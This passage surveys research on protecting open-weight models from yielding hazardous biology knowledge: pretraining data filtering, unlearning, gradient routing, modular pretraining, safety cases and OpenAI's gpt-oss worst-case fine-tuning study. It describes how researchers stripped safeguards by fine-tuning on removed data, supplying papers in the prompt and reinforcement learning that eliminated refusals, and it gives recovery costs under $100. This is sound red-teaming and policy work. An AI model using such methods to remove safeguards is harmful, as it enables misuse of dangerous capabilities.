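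Making a safeguard much more expensive to remove would not protect an open-weight model for long if one capable group was willing to spend the money. Rosati and colleagues expect the need for a large training budget to deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a government set on building weapons. Once someone has removed the safeguard and posted the restored weights, other people can easily copy the files and use them without any skill or training budget.

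## Leaving the knowledge out of training

Unlearning, circuit breaking and TAR all start from a model that has already learned the hazardous material. A developer can instead filter that material out of the training data, so that the model learns little of it in the first place. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining. Knowledge left out at that stage should therefore be harder to add later. Łucki and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to remove all dangerous text from trillions of tokens, but a filter doesn't have to catch everything if the documents it misses are too few for a model to learn much from them.

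### Training on filtered data

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tested this by pretraining models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions of it.

Their filter has two stages. For the first stage, a language model read about 15,000 papers from WMDP's biology forget set and listed technical terms that were unlikely to appear in ordinary text. The team kept 6,178 terms for which these hazardous papers contained at least 40% of the occurrences in the team's biology collection. A program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the web documents passed this check and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents estimated how likely each remaining document was to be hazardous.

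The classifier is meant to reduce the term list's false alarms. On a varied set of test documents, the term list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Together, the two stages added less than 1% to the training compute.

The team trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a second phase, on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and question-and-answer material. For the "strong" filter, they dropped every document that the term list flagged, 8% of the web documents and 9% of those in the second phase. For the "weak" filter, they added the classifier in the second phase and dropped only 5% of the documents there. They repeated a little of the filtered data so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. The table gives percent accuracy.

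| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP biology, 868 questions without known shortcuts | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| WMDP biology, answer options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Filtering hardly changed the models' general abilities. The filtered models did no better than chance when the answer options were hidden, but stayed above chance when the options were shown, perhaps because ordinary biology helps to eliminate wrong answers. The unfiltered model was also weak. The team stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full test, so filtering could lower its score by only about 12 points on the hardest version. A stronger model would learn more hazardous knowledge without a filter, and these results don't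 show how much of that learning a filter would prevent.

### Hostile and harmless fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the papers in the WMDP biology forget set. They made two passes through the papers, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. Łucki and colleagues had stopped their fine-tuning tests at 3,000 steps, and Tamirisa and colleagues had stopped at 500. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training.

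The models' resistance is a matter of degree, because training on the forget set teaches them exactly what the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant for up to 10,000 steps. A later study of protein models, co-written by other researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes the same experiment as recovering the lost performance within up to 10,000 steps. By both accounts, the attack required roughly 10,000 steps of training.

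The harmless fine-tuning is better evidence of what is in the weights. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Both kinds of model had the same extra training, so that training alone can't explain the recovery. The circuit-broken model's answers must have come from knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed but left in the weights, while the filtered models had little of that knowledge to recover.

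The contrast also shows that after true removal, a model should learn nothing about the subject from unrelated text and learn it slowly from relevant text. The models in the ETH Zurich study behaved differently, largely recovering after ten general biology examples.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by searching for changes to the activations that would make a model answer 32 sample questions correctly, then applying the same changes to other questions. This raised multiple-choice accuracy more than expected, but the attack failed when the answer options were hidden. They suspect that it had brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

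The team also tried to improve on filtering by teaching the models false biology. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set with errors, then mixed the result into the second phase of training. This slowed relearning slightly on the multiple-choice questions. In most other tests it gave no benefit, and it often raised the models' scores. Since false statements can't teach correct facts, the scores may have risen because text that sounds like biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

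### Hazardous text in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information that appears in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract. A search tool could supply such passages automatically.

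Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking added often failed to find the answer even when it was in the prompt. They also resisted worked examples in the prompt and direct changes to the activations better than models with filtering alone. But no defence the team tested withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the abstract, and anyone who has downloaded a model can do both.

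O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right text can also read it without a model, so the model may add little. This fits their experiment, for which they requested questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract. The experiment therefore shows that a filtered model can look up an answer, but not whether it could combine dozens of papers into a workable plan, which would be more useful to an attacker.

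A company that keeps its weights private could use this weakness to its advantage by connecting a filtered model to a library of sensitive papers that only approved users can access. A developer who publishes the weights can't control who gives the model such papers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences available but advises against relying on it alone, partly because the missing knowledge can be supplied during use and partly because researchers can't yet tell which training documents produce which abilities.

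Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of which was trained on data without toxic and harmful text. Fine-tuning made the filtered model comply with harmful requests almost as readily as the unfiltered one, and worked examples in the prompt made it comply more readily than the unfiltered one. They suggest that developers can keep a model from learning a precise fact by removing the few documents it comes from, but that a willingness to comply doesn't depend on any particular fact.

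### Recovery for less than $100

In October 2026, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the biosecurity group SecureBio, Oxford and elsewhere tested filtering on protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in missing letters, which teaches it a good deal about which proteins work. Biologists use these models to predict the effects of mutations, and developers often publish the weights. Some developers, including those of the models ESM3-open and Evo 2, have left viral data out of training as a safeguard.

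Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training the same model at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on both filtered and unfiltered data. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of some 50 million sequences. A narrower one removed only the viral proteins, about 0.9%.

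The loss was specific to viral proteins and grew with model size. One test measured the rank correlation between predicted effects of mutations and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest model size to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model but only 0.071 for the model trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, the scores rose by 0.232 and 0.231.

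Most of the loss, though, was in retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models handled best. In several other families, the effect on mutation predictions was close to zero or too uncertain to judge. The team also had the budget for only one training run for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between sizes may be due to chance.

They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral sequences. At every model size, average performance on viral proteins returned to that of the unfiltered models, while performance on other proteins fell slightly. Restoring the 3-billion-parameter model's ability to fill in missing amino acids took the most compute, between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations).

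To convert this into money, Maiwald and colleagues assumed that the attacker rents an H100, a processor widely used for AI training. It can perform at most $989\times10^{12}$ operations per second, and they assumed that fine-tuning achieves 34% of that. At the upper end of the range, the attack takes

$$\frac{24\times10^{18}}{0.34\times 989\times10^{12}\times 3{,}600}\approx 19.8\ \text{hours}.$$

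At $4 an hour, that comes to about $79. The lower end comes to about $47.

The same conversion works for the language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so their longest attack needed about

$$6\times(6.9\times10^{9})\times(305\times10^{6})\approx 12.6\times10^{18}\ \text{operations}.$$

That is about ten hours on an H100, or $42. From the computing time that O'Brien and colleagues reported, Maiwald and colleagues estimated that one attack would cost about $50 and concluded that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. Pretraining one of these models took about 15,600 H100 hours, so undoing the filter takes less than a thousandth as much computing.

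The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training text and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect finding the text to be the harder part. Their attack used 24,453 papers that the WMDP team had selected as part of a project costing more than $200,000. That budget also paid for writing and checking thousands of test questions, so collecting the papers must have cost less. A collection of truly dangerous documents would probably take more expertise to assemble than this deliberately milder one.

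For protein models, the obstacle is even lower because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data as well as to models. In support of this, they found that removing only some viral families from training reduced performance mostly on those families, so the models had not learned much about them from other viruses. But the amount of data needed may be small. The 650-million-parameter model regained its performance on human pathogens from biosecurity control lists with 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs of compute. Regaining performance on viruses that infect bacteria, together with unclassified ones, took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs.

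### How filtering scales

A filter that works on whole documents must either discard the harmless text around a dangerous paragraph or let the paragraph through. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, proposed filtering individual tokens instead. As early evidence that short passages matter, they cite GPT-2, a 2019 language model that learned some French from quotations in English web pages. Their classifier marks the tokens that belong to the unwanted subject. The training program then either skips those tokens when it updates the weights or replaces them with a blank marker.

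They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect of filtering by how much less compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the compute to match the document-filtered model and about 1/7,000 to match the model trained with blanked-out tokens. Both gaps widened with scale, as in the protein models.

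Rathi and Radford found that the models trained with blanked-out tokens learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model, although never having seen a subject might make it harder to learn to refuse questions about it. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

The 7,000-fold gap is measured before anyone attacks the model. Fine-tuning closes it much faster than training from scratch would. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as an RMU model to reach the unfiltered model's level on medical text. RMU was only 1.5 times as easy to undo as document filtering, the kind of filtering O'Brien and colleagues used.

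This is a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found, perhaps because the two teams measured different things. Predicting medical text well depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up quickly. WMDP tests knowledge of particular facts, which a model can learn only from text that contains them.

The results also differ on whether larger filtered models are harder to restore. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. Part of the difference comes from how much pretraining text each team used. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, as developers usually do, so the same amount of fine-tuning is a smaller share of a larger model's pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues gave models of every size the same 315 billion tokens.

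The evidence for the largest model is also weaker than the dollar figures suggest. Between 150 million and 650 million parameters, the computing needed for recovery rose at least ninefold while the model grew about fourfold, so the larger model must have needed more data. But the 3-billion-parameter model takes 4.1 times as much computing to process a token as the 650-million-parameter model. Dividing its 14 to 24 exaFLOPs by 4.1 gives 3.4 to 5.9, which includes the 4.1 to 4.6 measured at 650 million. The largest model may therefore have needed no more data than the 650-million-parameter model.

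Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning during pretraining in *DETER*. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used the most clearly medical ones for unlearning. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on those documents, pushing the model to predict them worse. The table shows how much medical text each of their largest models (about 1 billion parameters) then needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting such text.

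| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20× |

Gradient ascent tends to ruin a finished model. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that it does less damage during pretraining because the model keeps learning everything else from the ordinary training steps. Its advantage over filtering alone grew from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1 billion, although they used somewhat gentler settings at the largest size.

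Even so, fine-tuning overcame every method. Document filtering failed after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and the strongest method failed after roughly 0.01% as many tokens as the model had seen in pretraining. The models are small and medicine isn't a weapons subject, so the absolute numbers may not apply to larger models or weapons knowledge. The results do show that an attacker may still need very little fine-tuning data after a twentyfold improvement.

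### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

Filtering depends on labels, so any hazardous document that the classifier misses stays in the training data. Filtering also leaves the developer without a model for legitimate virology, unless they train a second one. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method to address both problems. The developer trains on all the data but steers what the model learns about the hazardous subject into a small set of weights, then deletes those weights.

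*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes an improved version. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer. On documents labelled hazardous, the whole network makes the predictions, but the training program changes only the reserved weights. On clearly harmless documents, the program temporarily sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Documents with uncertain labels are used to train the whole network as usual. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

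The method tolerates missing labels because of an effect called absorption. Once the set-aside weights start to specialize in a subject, unlabelled documents on that subject also mostly change those weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to delete. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the set-aside weights, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Filtering with the same labels would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

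They also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and deleted its knowledge of biology. Fine-tuning restored that knowledge after 92 million tokens of biology text. It took the same number of tokens when a strict filter had removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science from the training data along with biology, 85 million when a filter had removed only biology articles, and 13 million after RMU. The deletion method also slowed the model's learning of other subjects, equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute.

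Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive subject its own module, a small extra block of weights in every layer. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. One training run produced a model that works with any combination of the modules switched on. Matching five of those combinations by filtering the training data would take five runs.

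They scored each model on a subject by the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same performance. When they labelled only half of the data, the modular model scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, compared with 0.85 for the filtered model. A score of 0.60 is far from complete ignorance. Much of the skill in predicting technical text is general language ability, which the model needs for everything else. With complete labels, modular models performed much like filtered ones from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and in both kinds the gap on removed subjects widened with scale.

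A developer would delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights, so an attacker would have to teach the model those subjects again. Roland and colleagues tested this retraining with only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect a larger attack to recover some of the ability, as it would from a filtered model. They haven't tested whether the separation survives the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

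## Arguing that a model is safe to release: gpt-oss and the place of unlearning

A developer who wants to publish a model's weights has to turn test results like these into a decision. One tool for this is the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a reasoned, documented argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The system counts as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Industries such as energy and transport adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that developers could follow design rules without thoroughly assessing the safety of their systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that safety cases now feature in the safety policies of leading AI developers. Critics say safety cases can give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that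 there is little empirical evidence that they work.

A safety case states an objective, an argument that the system meets it, the evidence for that argument, and the conditions under which it holds. In an illustration by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. The illustration allows for a year of improvements in prompting and software tools, and for some further training. Once the model improves beyond that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case. Replacing the safety case works only if the developer can still withdraw the model. Public weights can't be withdrawn, so the first safety case has to cover everything anyone will ever do to them.

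### Two claims about hazardous knowledge

*Safety Cases* (2024) distinguishes an inability argument, that a system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, from a control argument, that it could not do so given the measures around it. For hazardous knowledge, the inability argument is that the model lacks the knowledge, and the control argument is that people cannot get it out of the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists suppressing a model's capabilities alongside refusal training, as a mitigation in a control argument. The recovery experiments suggest that unlearning does belong there, even though it sounds like a way to support an inability argument.

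An argument that the model lacks the knowledge has four steps:

1. The model fails tests of the knowledge in ordinary use.
2. It fails because its weights no longer hold the knowledge.
3. It cannot rebuild the knowledge from what it has kept.
4. Nobody can put the knowledge back at a price that a plausible attacker would pay.

A low WMDP score is evidence for step 1. Step 2 requires evidence that the knowledge can't be recovered by a range of attacks that are adapted to the method and don't reteach the knowledge. The argument usually fails at this step, because such attacks have mostly succeeded on facts learned in pretraining. Step 3 requires tests of whole tasks, while WMDP tests single facts.

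A developer who had proved step 2 would still have to prove step 4 separately. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs examples in which a model holds no information about a dataset but recovers in a single step of fine-tuning. Recovery can also speed up or slow down while the information in the weights stays the same. The rescaling trick behind SpecDef shows how this can happen, since it changes how a model learns without changing its outputs. Removal is useful, but a developer still has to measure how much it costs to undo, which was under $100 for the filtered models in the previous section.

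The claim that people cannot extract the knowledge needs different evidence. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes such evidence for a hypothetical AI assistant. The developer hires people to attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort a successful attack takes. The developer then uses a quantitative model to estimate how much misuse that effort deters, and keeps updating the estimate while the assistant is in use in order to respond if someone finds an easier attack.

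This argument fails in two ways once the weights are published. The developer can no longer see how people use the model or respond when a safeguard fails, and the estimate of effort no longer applies to each attacker separately. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts potential attackers into four groups, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. A safeguard might stop nearly everyone in the first group, but they can download a version from which someone in another group has already removed it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. This is often inexpensive, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a team that undid the safety tuning of a 70-billion-parameter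 Llama 2 model for less than $200.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The larger one has about 117 billion weights but runs on a single 80-gigabyte processor. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals, and that it could not then add safeguards or revoke access. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and trained the models to refuse dangerous requests. It tried to find out how dangerous the larger model could become if attackers modified it, and did not base its argument on either safeguard surviving.

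The argument has two parts:

$$\max_{a\in A} C(a(\theta)) < C_{\text{High}}, \qquad \max_{a\in A} C(a(\theta)) - C_{\text{open}} \le \delta$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the released weights, $a$ for one of the attacks $A$ that a realistic attacker could carry out, and $C$ for the dangerous capability of the resulting model. $C_{\text{High}}$ is the level at which OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches this level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. $C_{\text{open}}$ is the capability of the best open model already available, and $\delta$ is a small margin. Both parts of the argument concern the model's capability after the attack, so the argument works the same way whether the knowledge was absent, hidden or in plain view beforehand, and it does not require removing that knowledge.

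In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as attackers on OpenAI's behalf. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This budget is generous, given that training gpt-oss-120b took OpenAI 2.1 million hours on H100 processors, which would cost about $8.4 million at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assumed.

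The attack used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. Wallace and colleagues first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to research questions by browsing the web and added specialist material, including WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string.

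### What the tests found

The table compares the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's o3, three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and human experts. The main closed model was o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below the High level. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals. The expert scores are rough reference points and were calculated differently from test to test.

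| Biology test | Expert score | Against experts | Against o3 | Against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | Below | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
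| Problems with unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The fine-tuned model was good at answering written questions but weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. SecureBio, which helped build WMDP, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Fine-tuning for cybersecurity achieved little. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. None of the models completed any of five simulated network intrusions without hints. Most of the gain in biology had come from removing refusals and adding the browser, but in cybersecurity the original model had never refused, and browsing helped it make progress on only 4% of tasks. It failed mainly for general reasons, such as managing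 its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but the number would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

They also found no sign that OpenAI's data filtering had made gpt-oss worse at biology. OpenAI had reused a filter from an earlier model and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. With refusals removed, gpt-oss still matched o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. O'Brien and colleagues got much better results from filtering, perhaps because they dropped every document their filter flagged, while a model can still learn a great deal from half of a large dataset.

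OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, and OpenAI published the weights.

### What outside reviewers could check

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the fine-tuning method before the release, as did SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. Six recommendations were urgent, and METR considers five of them carried out and the sixth partly addressed.

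OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for the High level in biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or explain its reasoning. This matters because o3, the model gpt-oss was compared with, was already close to the High level. At the time, o3 had beaten the expert score in three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations, falling short only on the one about errors in published protocols. It later fell short on the one about unpublished protocols as well. Outsiders can confirm that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was roughly as capable as o3 or somewhat less so, but not how far either model was below the High threshold.

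METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review its account before publication. OpenAI asked for one substantive cut, a comparison between the draft and published versions of the study. METR says the process did not change its conclusions.

Some weaknesses in the study make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated what an attacker could already get from those. Other weaknesses make gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training data was limited, the software tools were simple, and the team did not try further pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues had attacked their own filtered models with such text. The first part of the argument depends on the strongest realistic attack, but a study can measure only the attacks it runs. A stronger attack could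 therefore overturn the result, just as one can overturn a claim that knowledge is gone.

The threat model also leaves out a plausible scenario. METR describes a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and publishes the new weights, which other people then develop further. No single attacker would then need a budget of millions of dollars.

### Why the argument weakens as models improve

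SecureBio tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss against DeepSeek R1, then the strongest open model available, and found gpt-oss generally better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out before OpenAI had finished its study, and OpenAI found them competitive in follow-up tests. These releases raised $C_{\text{open}}$, which made the second part of the argument easier to satisfy even though gpt-oss was no safer than before.

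*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even if each looks acceptable alone. Suppose every developer allows its model to score up to two points higher than the best existing open model on some test of dangerous capability. Ten releases could then raise the highest score among open models by 20 points without anyone breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

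The absolute part of the argument fails once a fine-tuned model reaches the High level. OpenAI had already begun treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, a month before the gpt-oss release. Wallace and colleagues think that even small open models may reach that level if progress continues at a similar pace, and that safe releases will then need new approaches, such as ways to stop users from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks.

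A developer in that position could keep the weights private. To publish them, it would have to show that attackers with realistic resources cannot recover the capability. Reliable removal would be most valuable here, but neither unlearning nor the tamper-resistant methods tested so far can provide it.

### Unlearning as one layer in a served model

A company that serves its model through an interface can rely less on unlearning, because it also has filters and monitoring. Barez and colleagues think unlearning should be one component of such a system. If a jailbreak gets past the filters and the refusal training, an unlearned model may still give a useless answer.

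How much protection unlearning adds depends on whether it fails on the same requests as the other safeguards. Suppose a filter stops 90% of hazardous requests and unlearning spoils 80% of the answers. If the two fail independently, 2% of requests get a useful answer. If every request that gets past the filter also avoids the effect of unlearning, 10% do, the same as with the filter alone. Some overlap is likely with RMU, because particular words trigger its noise, as they might trigger a simple filter. Łucki and colleagues avoided much of the noise by making small changes to the questions.

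Unlearning also lets a company keep the original model for vetted users, as Li and colleagues proposed. Barez and colleagues give the example of detailed information about software vulnerabilities, which security professionals need but which would be dangerous for others to have. Suppression is enough for this arrangement as long as both sets of weights stay on the company's servers.

Some of the benefit of unlearning carries over to open-weight models. Most people run a downloaded model without modifying it, and an unlearned model is less likely to give them dangerous help by accident. Someone with bad intentions and no technical skill would have to find a copy with the knowledge restored, or someone willing to make one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls unlearning an important frontier for developers of open models, though it describes the technique as early-stage and technically demanding.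 These are good reasons to apply unlearning before a release that is acceptable on other grounds, but they do not justify releasing a model whose original version would be too dangerous to publish.

### Dual-use objections

Even perfect removal would have drawbacks. Barez and colleagues mainly object that the same knowledge can be useful or harmful depending on who has it, while an edit to the weights applies to everyone. A developer who serves a model can offer separate versions to different users, but one who publishes a single set of weights has to choose one policy for all of them.

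They also worry that a model that has unlearned how security vulnerabilities work might fail to recognise and avoid them in a new context. Safety measures may therefore depend on some of the knowledge that a developer wants to delete. A company could use a second model that still has the knowledge to screen requests, but with open weights, users could run the main model without the second one.

Other side effects are harder to predict. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model that has lost one route to a dangerous chemical might propose another that is harder to detect. Repeated unlearning can also degrade a model, because each round starts from a model that the previous round damaged. Combining several safety techniques may make the damage worse.

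Their paper surveys open problems and reports no experiments of its own, so some of these concerns are better supported than others. The alternative chemical route is a conjecture, but the damage to neighbouring knowledge is well documented, for example in RMU's effect on ordinary virology and computer security questions. A developer would have to weigh that loss against a reduction in risk that may not last if the weights are open.

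### Open releases in late 2026

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* puts open models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, based on estimates from 2024 and 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says the gap has since narrowed considerably. In OpenAI's tests of practical biology knowledge, for example, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's leading closed model, and DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 did about as well.

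Even if open-weight models lag closed ones by 6 to 12 months, a capability that a closed developer protects with filters and monitoring may be available without those protections within a year. The concern now extends beyond researchers. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States now consider a major AI-assisted terrorist attack a credible possibility.

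Few developers besides OpenAI have published tests of this kind. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open models released between January and October 2025. For six families, the documentation mentioned some kind of safety-related data curation. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests in which the developer had tampered with the model, and none mentioned a staged release or training for tamper resistance. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it.

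One of the ten was GLM-4.5, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, whose report mentioned none of these measures. Z.AI took more care with GLM-5.3 in 2026. By its own account, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then opened wider access through an interface, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders time to prepare and can reveal a problem while the developer can still stop the release, but it doesn't make the weights any harder to modify once they are published.

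Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, described this release in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026. They recommend judging an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it, and setting the danger threshold lower than for a closed model because the developer loses control after release. They say the developer should suspend the release if a model crosses a red line. They accept the finding that unlearning obscures hazardous knowledge rather than removing it, and they advise developers to report wider uncertainty about the risk remaining after safeguards. The framework is voluntary, but Z.AI's endorsement of these conclusions is notable because the company publishes frontier weights itself.

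Official positions have also moved towards testing what attackers can do. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor the risks and act on them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers should not release open models without additional testing that accounts for fine-tuning by bad actors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that a worst-case assessment requires malicious fine-tuning, and calls for more robust unlearning.

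Rules about who is responsible are less settled. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that, under the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, providers of open models that pose systemic risk are expected to evaluate them, test them adversarially and report serious incidents. Someone who modifies a model enough to change its capabilities or risks significantly becomes a provider too. In China, the national cybersecurity standards committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on prohibited uses and warn users about the risks. Such rules can influence companies that want to stay in business but offer little protection against someone who strips a model's safeguards and uploads the result anonymously.
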